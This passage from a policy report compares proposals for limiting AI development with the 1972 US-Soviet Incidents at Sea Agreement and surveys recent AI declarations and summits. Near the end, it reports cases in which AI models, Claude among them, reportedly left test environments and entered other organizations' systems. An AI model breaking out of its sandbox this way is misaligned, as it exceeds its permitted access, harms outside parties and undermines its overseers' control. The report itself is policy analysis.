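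Much of this depends on judgment. An inspector can tell whether a run passed 10^24 FLOP, but two evaluators may disagree about whether a company took adequate time. Amodei also has a commercial interest in the outcome, since a slowdown that binds all the leading companies would let Anthropic be careful without losing ground to them. He wants to preserve the American lead and keep export controls on China, which gives Beijing little reason to slow down unless it fears the technology as much as he does.

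| | Draft treaty | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Amodei's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it would forbid | Training above 10^24 FLOP and research that would weaken that limit | Superintelligence and any system with a "precursor" trait; for a time, advanced development in general | No type of system, only progress too fast for safety work to keep up |
| Whom it would bind | Every country that joins, led by the United States and China | People and companies under American law | Anthropic first, then companies in democracies, then perhaps China |
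| Who would check | American and Chinese inspectors and a joint technical body | A new federal department | Outside evaluators inside each company |
| What would happen to today's models | They would keep running, with little further training | The most capable could become illegal | They would stay in use |

The acceleration that worries Amodei is also a problem for the draft treaty. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. Scher and colleagues focused on training because the models of August 2025 did not seem capable enough to help much in creating superintelligence. They warn that once such models exist, governments must control how people run them as well as how companies train new ones, which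 requires more intrusive checks. By this reasoning, the longer governments wait, the more a limit on building will also need limits on use.

### The case against treaty limits of either kind

Dodge, a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Hochberg, a physicist who has founded four semiconductor companies, object to all of these proposals and to treaty limits on use. They call it a "category error" to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and cap. (They disclose that an AI model wrote most of the section where the phrase appears.) A country's strength in AI comes from chips, electricity, model weights and engineers, which its civilian economy also needs, so a limit on building would hold back the economy along with the armed forces. A limit on use would be very hard to check, because one model can write a legal brief, draft a phishing message and help design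 a protein, and an inspector would find the same equipment in each case.

Their political argument is that a government will not give up something it considers essential to its power. They expect an agreement to bind only the United States, because the law would make American companies comply while the Chinese Communist Party could let Chinese companies cheat. They also see a selfish reason for China's interest in international rules, since China is behind in the leading models and the chips to run them, and slowing everyone down helps whoever is behind. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles, the Soviet Union's poor compliance with arms control treaties, and Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American program that shared nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. Some of that technology ended up in weapons programs.

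Some supporters of arms control share part of this pessimism. Simon Cleobury, who heads arms control work at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argued in *Barriers to New Arms Control Regulation on AI* (2023), a paper for the Singapore international studies school RSIS, that a comprehensive treaty was unlikely. The major military powers accept in principle that humans should be responsible for decisions about force, but they may not want to fix exactly where the limit on autonomy lies. Private companies control much of the technology, and checking how someone uses AI requires an openness that distrustful governments rarely show. He proposed instead that governments separately declare that they would never put AI in charge of nuclear weapons, and that the UN Security Council then endorse the declarations. This would still limit deployment, but governments could adopt it without negotiating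 a treaty.

Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to develop AI as fast as possible and to deny its rivals chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and skilled workers. This is in tension with their claim that inspectors cannot count what matters in AI. Export controls work only if a government can find out where chips go, and a government that can do this could also count chips for a treaty. The tasks differ in that a country can police its own exporters without anyone's permission, while treaty inspectors need the consent of the country they visit. But Dodge and Hochberg's own examples show that export controls can be evaded too. In Singapore, prosecutors accused three men of hiding the true destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and at least eleven Chinese organizations sought access to restricted chips through cloud services.

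The case against both kinds of limit also uses history selectively. Washington and Moscow each phased out more than four thousand warheads under the 1991 START treaty, with hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. Hostile governments have sometimes found a limit worth keeping, so hostility alone does not rule out an agreement on AI.

### Exchanging warning instead of limits

In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, looks for an agreement that would suit rivals who refuse to slow down. He imagines the United States and China promising to tell each other in advance about any training run above an agreed amount of computing, and to let monitors follow it. Neither country would have to limit the size of its runs. A country would break the agreement only by carrying out an undeclared or unmonitored run above that amount.

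National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and the operators of large chip clusters to keep records that they could not secretly alter. A technical office run by both governments would compare these records with lists of chips and other evidence, and ask for access to a site if something did not match. The governments would decide beforehand what counted as a serious breach and what its consequences would be.

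This resembles the notices that nuclear powers send one another before test launches of missiles. Like the naval agreement of 1972, it regulates conduct, but the conduct is building AI, not using it. It might therefore give some warning of a dangerous system before anyone finished training it, without requiring the restraint that Dodge and Hochberg think impossible. Governments could also learn of a rival's progress early enough to avoid a panicked effort to catch up.

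Daley says this requires both governments to expect the race to continue, with no small lead turning into a lasting monopoly, and to fear surprise more than they value secrecy. A government that thinks it can gain a permanent advantage by getting far enough ahead will refuse even to give warning, although the country behind might welcome the exchange. No monitoring technology can change this, because, as Daley writes, "Verification cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists."

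Even between willing governments, the exchange would miss some dangers. A model can gain new abilities when its owner uses more computing power to run it, with no new training run to declare. The monitoring would also reveal commercial and military secrets. A notice that arrived after a rival had trained and copied its model would be too late to act on. The agreement would give governments warning of a declared run but would not forbid it, even if the run produced a system that nobody could control.

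### Where the three positions part

Supporters of limits on use, supporters of limits on building, and critics of both disagree mainly about four things:

- **Whether anyone can safely own a very powerful model.** Supporters of limits on use think a government can keep one and honor its promises about it. Supporters of limits on building expect theft, accident or a change of policy to defeat those promises.
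- **Whether the race can have a winner.** If superintelligence would obey its builder, the leading country has a strong reason to refuse a cap, and perhaps even to refuse to give warning. If it would threaten its builder as much as anyone else, as Scher and colleagues believe, rivals have a common interest in not building it.
- **What outsiders can check.** Limits on use can rely on visible behavior, and limits on building on tracking chips and large training runs. Dodge and Hochberg think a hostile government could defeat either kind of checking.
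- **How much a single breach matters.** A country that breaks a rule on how drones pass each other may cause a collision. Dodge and Hochberg fear that a cheater would gain a lasting strategic advantage, and Scher and colleagues fear that it would kill everyone.

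## Did rivals find conduct easier to limit than arsenals? The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

On May 25, 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on how their warships and military aircraft should behave near each other. The next day, at the same Moscow summit, they signed two agreements that limited missiles and missile defenses. Few cases are better for comparing limits on conduct with limits on weapons, because the same two governments negotiated both in the same years and distrusted each other throughout.

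### Collisions in the Sea of Japan

In the 1950s most of the violence was in the air. American planes flew along Soviet borders, and sometimes across them, to find radars. McKinney (2019), reviewing the naval historian David Winkler's book *Incidents at Sea*, writes that more than a hundred airmen died. Satellites later took over much of this work. But after an American submarine fired a ballistic missile underwater in 1960, the Soviet Union began to expand its navy. It started with spy vessels disguised as trawlers, and by the late 1960s Soviet destroyers were also following American ships.

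Crews on both sides had orders that made collisions likely. In May 1967 the Soviet destroyer *Veskii* was watching the American aircraft carrier *Hornet* in the Sea of Japan. The *Veskii*'s captain later wrote that he had to come within 200 to 300 meters of a new type of American escort ship to photograph it. The American destroyer *Walker* had to keep Soviet ships away from the carrier. One way to do that is "shouldering", or pressing one's ship against an intruder to make it turn away. On May 10 the *Walker* and the *Veskii* scraped against each other, and the next day the *Walker* hit another Soviet destroyer.

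*The 1967 Walker–Besslednyi Collision* (Streifer and Sabitov, 2020) compares the two countries' accounts. Washington protested against Soviet harassment. Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, commander of the Soviet navy, told a newspaper that the American ship had rammed on purpose, since it had approached with its fenders already lowered. American officials wondered whether the Soviet captain had blundered, whether Moscow wanted an incident over Vietnam, or whether the collision was revenge for American planes buzzing Soviet cargo ships. One senator wanted the Pentagon to review its plans for using force. No one had fired a shot, and the officials who had to respond did not know whether the collision was deliberate.

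In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making repeated close passes by the carrier *Essex*. The whole crew died.

### Two short rounds of talks

By then Washington had proposed talks. The Federation of American Scientists dates the proposal to March 1968, while Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, dates it to April. Moscow accepted in November 1970. McKinney writes that Soviet officials apparently feared that one of their own young, inexperienced officers might start a confrontation between the superpowers.

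The delegations met in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington the following May. Smith writes in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that each session lasted nine days, and credits the speed to naval staffs holding a practical discussion away from politics. Politics also helped. During the first round, the two governments announced that President Nixon would visit Moscow, and Herbert Okun, deputy head of the American delegation, concluded that a deal was now certain because leaders like to have something to sign at a summit.

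The first round produced a provisional text that met every major American objective. John Warner, who led the American side, had no authority to discuss encounters between aircraft, and the Soviet delegation agreed to leave them for later. Sonnenfeldt (1971) warned in a White House memo, *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks*, that Moscow would withhold final approval until it got something on aircraft encounters. He thought an agreement was probably in the American interest but wanted a study first, to make sure further talks would protect "operational and intelligence interests". The final text included rules for aircraft approaching other aircraft.

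The hardest question was whether to set fixed minimum distances for ships and aircraft, as the Soviet side wanted. The U.S. Navy refused and wanted captains to follow the ordinary international rules for preventing collisions. Moss, a historian at the Naval War College, explains in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea* that the agreement was possible only because Moscow gave way in return for a promise to revisit the issue. The agreement assigned a committee to study whether "concrete fixed distances" would work. The two countries have never settled the question, and Russian officials raised it again in 2016 and 2017.

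The American refusal makes sense because the U.S. Navy did a lot of surveillance. A fixed distance would have kept its ships and planes away from the Soviet vessels they wanted to photograph, and it might have encouraged captains to go right up to the line. But it would also have been a much clearer rule, and Scharre and Lamberth's survey of past arms control found that simple rules last longest. The navies chose a vaguer rule that relied on judgment, so they needed some way to settle arguments about it afterward.

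### What the navies agreed to do

Raynova (2016), in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, sets out the main provisions:

- **Collisions.** Ships must stay well clear of each other and follow the international "rules of the road".
- **Formations.** A ship must not hinder the maneuvers of the other side's formation, and formations must not maneuver in busy shipping lanes.
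- **Spying.** A ship may watch the other side's ships, but from a distance that avoids any risk of collision, and without "embarrassing or endangering" them.
- **Signals.** Ships in sight of each other must use agreed signals to show what they are doing. They must also signal when they are exercising with submerged submarines.
- **Mock attacks.** Crews must not simulate an attack by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side. They must not launch objects toward its ships or light up their bridges.
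- **Ships that cannot easily turn.** Vessels must keep out of the way of ships that are launching or landing aircraft or taking on supplies.
- **Aircraft.** Pilots must approach the other side's ships and aircraft with the greatest caution. They must not simulate attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop dangerous objects near them.
- **Warnings.** Each side must announce dangerous activities on the high seas, as a rule three to five days ahead.
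- **Incidents.** The navies must exchange information about collisions and other incidents through their naval attachés, the officers posted to each other's capitals.
- **Review.** Delegations must meet every year to discuss how well the agreement is working.

The ban on mock attacks most directly addressed the danger of accidental war. A captain who sees a missile launcher swing toward his ship cannot tell whether the other crew is bluffing, and he may lose the ship if he waits to find out. When both navies stop bluffing, an aimed weapon becomes a more reliable warning, and captains have less reason to fire when no attack is coming.

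The agreement covered only the high seas, not coastal waters. Smith notes that American negotiators kept submarines out of it, apart from the warning signals. In 1973, a year after the signing, the first annual review meeting produced a protocol that extended the ban on mock attacks to merchant ships and other nonmilitary vessels.

### Did incidents fall?

*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) reports that incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years of the 1972 agreement taking effect. Pedrozo, a retired Navy lawyer, took these figures from a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral. Pedrozo does not explain who counted the incidents or what qualified as one.

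Incident counts depend heavily on what qualifies as an incident. Winkler's book *Incidents at Sea* lists about 250 hostile encounters, according to Bogart's review. Three years at 100 incidents a year would exceed that total, so the yearly figure must include many events too small for Winkler's list. Reporting has also been uneven. In March 2022 the U.S. Navy's *Update to Navy-Wide OPTASK Visual Information*, an order to the fleet, said that commanders were underreporting incidents with Russia. It warned that an encounter that looked "safe and professional" under one set of criteria could still break the 1972 rules. Officers could still miss violations fifty years after the signing, so a count from 1974 deserves some caution.

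Other evidence also suggests a decline, but without numbers. John Lehman, Navy Secretary under President Reagan, said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. McKinney reads Winkler's history as showing a steep decline in their number and severity. But these accounts are all American. McKinney's main criticism is that Winkler used almost no Russian sources, so the book does not show whether Soviet officers saw the same improvement or thought the Americans were usually at fault.

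Other changes in the early 1970s could also have caused a fall in incidents. Relations between the superpowers were improving. American forces left Vietnam in early 1973, which removed one source of friction over Soviet cargo ships. The Soviet officers who had worried Moscow were also gaining experience. Comparing one year before the agreement with one year after it cannot separate these causes.

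The agreement's influence is easier to see in particular episodes, especially from the early 1980s, when relations were getting worse. In September 1983 Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, and the Soviet navy then interfered with American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage. Washington protested through the channel the agreement provided. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) quotes Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, on the message to Moscow: "if the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out". The harassment stopped, and at the next annual review American officers found their Soviet counterparts eager to restore confidence.

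Each side changed its conduct after the other complained. Lehman told reporters in 1983 that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the annual meeting and it ended. Soviet officers complained about how American fighters joined up with their bombers, and the Americans changed their procedures. Better relations cannot explain these changes. The accounts come from American officers who were proud of the agreement, but Lehman was admitting that his own pilots had needed correcting.

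### The annual meeting

The airline lost the Soviet delegation's luggage on the way to the first review of the agreement, in Washington in May 1973. Vice Admiral Weinel, who led the American delegation, told Admiral Alekseyev that the Americans had not finished searching the bags. Alekseyev ordered breakfast, and for the rest of the visit he told people that Weinel was an honest man. Before the meeting, Weinel had instructed his own delegation not to boast, not to look for secrets, and to accept that the Russians might sometimes be right.

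That tone survived some serious disputes. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of eight violations around the *Harlan County*, an American vessel observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the U.S. Navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow that May. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how M. J. Cifrino, a Pentagon legal adviser, talked officials out of it by arguing that a delay might let Moscow claim that Washington had broken the agreement, and that the review was the proper place to complain about violations. The delegation went but skipped the lavish trips outside the capital.

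The Soviet hosts kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The agreement gave that navy prestige. The Soviet Union had always been a land power, and the meetings gave its sailors a direct relationship with the U.S. Navy that the Red Army did not have with the U.S. Army. The Soviet navy therefore had something to lose if the agreement collapsed. Captain Edward Melanson, who served on the American delegation, thought this was why Soviet officers worked so hard to save it after the airliner incident.

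Secrecy also helped. In a December 2023 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Winkler recalls a rubber stamp in the Navy's headquarters that marked papers for American and Soviet eyes only. Because neither side expected to read about the meetings in the newspapers, officers could admit mistakes. At one review in the mid-1980s, a Soviet admiral conceded that one of his pilots had broken the rules and said the pilot would be punished.

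### The missile agreements of the same week

The two agreements that Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed on May 26, 1972, took far longer to negotiate than the naval agreement. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defenses against missiles, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. The Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976, Volume XXXII, SALT I, 1969–1972*, dates the opening round in Helsinki to November 17, 1969, so the talks lasted two and a half years. The naval delegations needed two sessions of nine days.

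The difference in how long the two negotiations took nearly disappears if we count from 1968. On July 1 of that year, President Johnson announced that Moscow had agreed to missile talks, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval and Maritime Events, 1 July 1968–31 December 1969* (1970). The United States had proposed naval talks only a few months earlier, and both sets of talks ended in the same week of 1972. Moscow took about two and a half years to answer the naval proposal. The rules of conduct were quick to write once both governments wanted them, but reaching that point took as long as it did for missiles.

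| Agreement | Time at the table | What each side gave up | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Two nine-day sessions | Mock attacks and other harassment, but no ships, aircraft or spying | Still in place in December 2023 |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Two and a half years | A nationwide defense against missiles | 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Interim Agreement, 1972 | Two and a half years | Launchers beyond those already built or under construction, with some exceptions | Five years |
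| New START, 2010 | About a year | Deployed warheads, missiles and bombers above its ceilings | 15 years, until February 2026 |

The missile agreements required the United States to give up more than the naval agreement did. The United States dropped plans for a dozen missile defense sites, finished one in North Dakota, and closed it within months of its becoming operational. The Interim Agreement left the Soviet Union with more launchers, and the Senate responded by demanding equal numbers in any later treaty. The naval agreement needed no vote in Congress and left both fleets as large as before. The U.S. Navy mainly risked losing the freedom to watch Soviet ships closely, which it kept by refusing to set fixed minimum distances.

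The naval agreement has lasted partly because it renews automatically. It ran for three years and then renewed every three years unless a government gave notice, so neither side had to act to keep it in force when relations were bad. New START had a fixed term and allowed a single extension, which Washington and Moscow used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty lapsed on February 5, 2026, without a successor. Saving it would have required the two governments to negotiate something new while relations were poor.

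Rules about conduct also aged better than numerical limits did. The Interim Agreement limited launchers but not warheads, so both countries went on fitting more warheads to each missile. Washington left the ABM Treaty because it wanted a defense against smaller nuclear powers, which the treaty did not allow. By contrast, a rule against pointing weapons at a passing ship applies in much the same way to new weapons as to old ones.

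The comparison overstates the naval agreement's success in one important respect. The agreement did not reduce what either navy could destroy in a war, while the START treaties that followed removed thousands of warheads. Yuan Zhang, a Chinese historian, argues in a talk for the Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition* that both governments wanted fewer incidents only in ways that suited their other military aims, and that the agreement "merely changed the form of confrontation". Sonnenfeldt's concern for intelligence interests supports his first claim. But replacing collisions with complaints was still worthwhile, because complaints are much less likely to lead to deaths.

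### Still in force, with a gap for drones

The agreement has outlived the Soviet Union. *Navy chief* (Copp, 2016) reported that the U.S. Navy stopped most of its regular contact with the Russian navy after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, but that the annual meeting went ahead. The delegations met in Newport, Rhode Island, in 2017. The pandemic prevented a meeting in 2020, according to the U.S. Navy, and they met again in Moscow in May 2021. On March 8, 2022, two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Navy issued its order about underreporting, which was meant to strengthen the American position at the next consultations.

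It is less clear whether admirals have met since then. The agreement can formally stay in force without a meeting, but its vague rules worked because of the meetings.

Russian pilots have tested those rules for years. In February 2017 an attack jet flew within 200 yards of the destroyer *Porter* in the Black Sea, at a height of 300 feet and more than 500 knots. That November a fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol plane. Moss proposes fixed distances, which Moscow asked for in 1971, and thinks such cases strengthen the argument for them. American commanders have a duty to defend their ships against "hostile intent", and a pilot's intent is hard to judge at that speed. Radar and satellite navigation now make distance easy to measure, and cameras make violations easy to prove.

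Shugart noted that the rules did not protect the American drone that a Russian fighter struck over the Black Sea in March 2023, because it had no crew. The 1972 text defines aircraft as "manned" military craft, which seemed natural when almost all military aircraft had crews. His proposals and the incidents agreement proposed by Horowitz and Scharre are meant to close that gap.

The agreement's wording probably mattered less than it seems. Russia was fighting a major war nearby and had reasons to want American surveillance farther away. A rule covering drones would have let Washington complain formally, as it did in 1983, but that complaint worked because the Soviet navy valued the relationship. No Americans died when the drone was lost, which made it easier for Washington to respond with restraint.

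### Why it worked less well with China

American officials have tried several times to build a similar agreement with Beijing. In January 1998 the two defense ministries agreed to hold annual talks on maritime safety. The Americans kept the phrase "incidents at sea" out of the title because it sounded too much like the Cold War. The agreement had no system of signals between ships. Pacific navies later filled that gap with the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which twenty-one of them reaffirmed in 2014. That November Washington and Beijing signed a memorandum with rules for encounters between ships, including a ban on simulated attacks much like the one in the 1972 agreement. They added rules for aircraft in 2015.

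The 1998 talks did not prevent a collision in April 2001 between a Chinese fighter and an American reconnaissance plane near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for eleven days. In March 2009, five Chinese vessels harassed an American surveillance ship, the *Impeccable*. Two of them tried to snag its towed sonar cable and then stopped in front of it, forcing it to make an emergency stop.

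The 2014 rules may have worked better at first. American military officials said in 2015 that no incidents as severe as those of 2013 and 2014 had occurred since, according to the shipping news site Marine Link. But dangerous encounters continued, including one in 2023 in which a Chinese fighter flew too close to an American B-52 bomber.

Pedrozo had argued in 2012 that the 1972 model would not work with China. Some of his reasons are weaker now. He thought a naval agreement would flatter a second-rate fleet, but China now has more warships than the United States. His point about who does the harassing remains more convincing. Only one of the five vessels that surrounded the *Impeccable* belonged to the Chinese navy. The others were two civilian patrol ships and two cargo ships, which an agreement between navies would not have bound.

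Washington and Beijing also disagree about where the rules should apply. Under the law of the sea, a coastal state controls the resources within 200 nautical miles of its shore. China claims it may also restrict foreign military activity there, and the United States rejects this. The Soviet and American navies both wanted access to every ocean, and they met all over the world. A Soviet captain who harassed a carrier in the Mediterranean could expect an American captain to do the same to a Soviet cruiser elsewhere, and both navies knew they would soon meet again. American ships operate near China's coast far more often than Chinese ships operate near America's, so Beijing has less to fear from retaliation in kind.

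China may even gain from the danger. Shugart writes that Chinese officials seem to raise the perceived risk on purpose to discourage American operations near China, and that they seem to treat military hotlines as a reward for good behavior. Admiral Samuel Paparo, then the nominee to lead American forces in the Pacific, said in 2023 that he believed Chinese crews had orders to be more aggressive. If so, better rules for pilots would not help much, because the 1972 agreement dealt with captains who took risks their governments did not want.

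Beijing has also repeatedly cut off military talks, usually over Taiwan. The Soviet and American reviews were never suspended for long. The longest delay Winkler describes was six months in 1985, after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany. Winkler suspects that an arrangement between two defense ministries carries too little weight in the Chinese system, and he recommends an agreement between the two governments, like the 1972 one. He also thinks publicity has made it harder to admit fault. An admiral who first learns of a close pass from a social media video is unlikely to say his own pilot was wrong.

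One Soviet dispute resembled the Chinese one. In February 1988 two American warships sailed through waters that Moscow claimed off Crimea, to assert a right of "innocent passage", and Soviet ships rammed both of them. The 1972 rules did not apply so close to the coast. At that summer's review the Soviets called such voyages needlessly provocative, and Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, the head of the American delegation, agreed and recommended backing off. In September 1989, at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, Moscow accepted the right of innocent passage, and Washington acknowledged that it no longer needed to demonstrate that right there. McKinney thinks a similar trade might work in the South China Sea, with China openly accepting the principle and the United States quietly sailing there less often.

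## What has been agreed about the use of AI

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement required the US and Soviet navies to stop doing things their crews did regularly, such as aiming guns at each other's ships. Since 2023, governments and companies have made a series of promises about how they will use AI, mostly about keeping people in charge of weapons, but it is much harder to name anything that any of them has stopped doing as a result.

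### What large groups of governments have promised

In February 2023, at a summit on military AI in The Hague, the United States presented a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. That November, it issued a revised text together with dozens of other governments. More than fifty governments have now endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia have not.

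These governments promise to check that their military AI complies with the law of war, to test it, to train the people who use it, and to have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses. They also promise to be able to respond when a system behaves in unintended ways, for example by "disengaging or deactivating deployed systems". The declaration is not legally binding and includes no way to check compliance, so each government decides for itself how much testing is enough.

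The February text had one stricter sentence, which asked states to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". This was the clause closest to a prohibition, and the November text, which dozens of governments endorsed, omits it.

The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. China first made a similar promise in November 2024, when President Biden met President Xi Jinping in Lima. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, reported that the two leaders had agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Both governments included the statement in their published accounts of the meeting, but they signed nothing and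 arranged no way to verify compliance.

The Lima wording covers less than the 2022 promise. An AI system could read the radar data, conclude that missiles are on their way and recommend a launch, and a president with six minutes to decide could accept the recommendation. A human would have made the decision, so this would comply with the Lima statement. The 2022 promise would also require human control over the actions that inform the decision, which is the stage where a software error would cause harm.

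In 2025, the United Nations General Assembly's disarmament committee passed a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems, by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions. Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding. The United States and Russia voted against it, even though the United States had already promised several times to keep nuclear weapons under human control. The most likely explanation is that nuclear powers are willing to describe their own practice but do not want other countries telling them how to run their command systems.

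### The talks on autonomous weapons

The longest-running effort concerns weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that contains the protocol on blinding lasers.

In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, including the United States, Russia and China, adopted eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons by consensus. One reads: "Human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained". The principles are not binding, and a government could satisfy this one by naming an officer to take the blame for whatever a machine does. In 2023 the parties asked the convention's group of governmental experts to draft elements of an "instrument", without settling whether it would be a treaty, and to report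 to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The UN secretary-general wanted a binding agreement by 2026.

Delegates have mostly worked from a two-part approach. It would ban autonomous weapons that cannot be used in line with the law of war and limit how the others are deployed, for instance by restricting the kinds of targets they may attack, the area they cover and how long they operate.

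The obstacle is the consensus rule, which lets any one government block a text. Russia has opposed a binding treaty throughout. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution on autonomous weapons, with Russia among the three, and a year later the United States also voted no. A protocol to the convention takes effect only six months after twenty countries accept it, so no rule from these talks could bind an army before the middle of 2027. Even then it would bind only the countries that join, and those with the most reason to build such weapons could stay out.

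### Washington and Beijing talk about AI

Trump and Xi, the presidents of the two leading AI powers, agreed to hold government talks on AI when Trump visited China in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The talks began in September. They were the first of their kind under Trump, as the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) explained when the plans became public.

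Xi then made a state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to a dialogue "to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits", with the next round in November, and to a communication channel for AI-related incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to the Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said they would also jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to PTI's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

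Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel in November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency, quotes him as saying that either side could promptly warn the other about a serious incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that officials have not publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. There is also no public definition of "serious". The July attack on Hugging Face involved an American company's agents and an American victim, and it is not obvious that Washington would have considered it Beijing's concern.

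Which agencies lead the talks also matters. In an earlier round of AI talks, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. China treated those talks more as a way to steady the overall relationship. The September 2026 round took place within the two countries' trade consultations, a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Treasury has been the main American voice on AI.

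This arrangement might help, since Beijing has stronger reasons to keep trade talks going than to continue the military talks it has often suspended. But a channel that belongs to the trade talks could also become something to bargain with in the next tariff dispute. The Soviet and American naval reviews survived partly because the officers who ran them dealt only with ships.

In September the White House also announced that both countries had agreed to refer to artificial intelligence as "super intelligence", the label Trump prefers, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Two months later, the Chinese government's English account of the next summit still used "artificial intelligence".

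### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met again on November 19, 2026, in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI and called it one of the major achievements of the trip.

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent, who described the understanding in three ways in one interview. The broadest version was that humans should always take part in any military decision that AI makes. A narrower version was that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". ("SI" is the administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence", but here it means AI in general, not the far more powerful systems that others call superintelligence.) The narrowest was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

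These versions would have very different effects. The broadest would seem to forbid the defensive guns on some warships, which have an automatic mode that fires at incoming missiles without waiting for an order. The narrowest would forbid almost nothing that exists, because a human is involved in launching the operation even when a general orders an offensive and then releases a thousand drones that choose their own targets. "Involved" would also cover the person who switches the system on.

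The Chinese account does not mention a military understanding. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The article presents this as Xi's view, but lists an action plan for "strategic stability" as agreed. Trump told reporters only that he and Xi thought guardrails for AI were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). On the same day, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

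Chinese officials may regard the exchange as a conversation, or Bessent may have made more of it than the two leaders did. Either way, the Lima statement is better established, because both governments published the same sentence. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work. Without a text, neither government has anything to cite when it wants to complain. The 1972 rules were vague too, but the American admirals who protested in 1983 could name the agreement that Soviet ships were breaking.

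### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, a few days after Xi left Washington, Trump and the heads of American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes what it asks of companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

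- Internal controls should monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack into or enter other systems in unintended ways.
- A separate team inside the company should check that those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator should check them too.
- An independent committee of the company's board should receive all the reports and see that someone fixes the problems.

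The clause about hacking responds to recent accidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and then into other organizations' systems, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. The clause resembles a connectivity limit, but it specifies a result to avoid rather than a particular network or tool. Unlike most limits on use, it also applies to unreleased models, because it covers training.

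The accord creates no new legal duties. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. He also said that the companies should police themselves. The same afternoon, The New York Times gave a reason to doubt that approach, reporting that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. A board committee with its own auditor might have forced the executives to listen, but a company that never set one up would break no law. According to the text, laws or regulations may eventually make sense, and Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called the accord "a start".

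### Anthropic's two limits and the Pentagon

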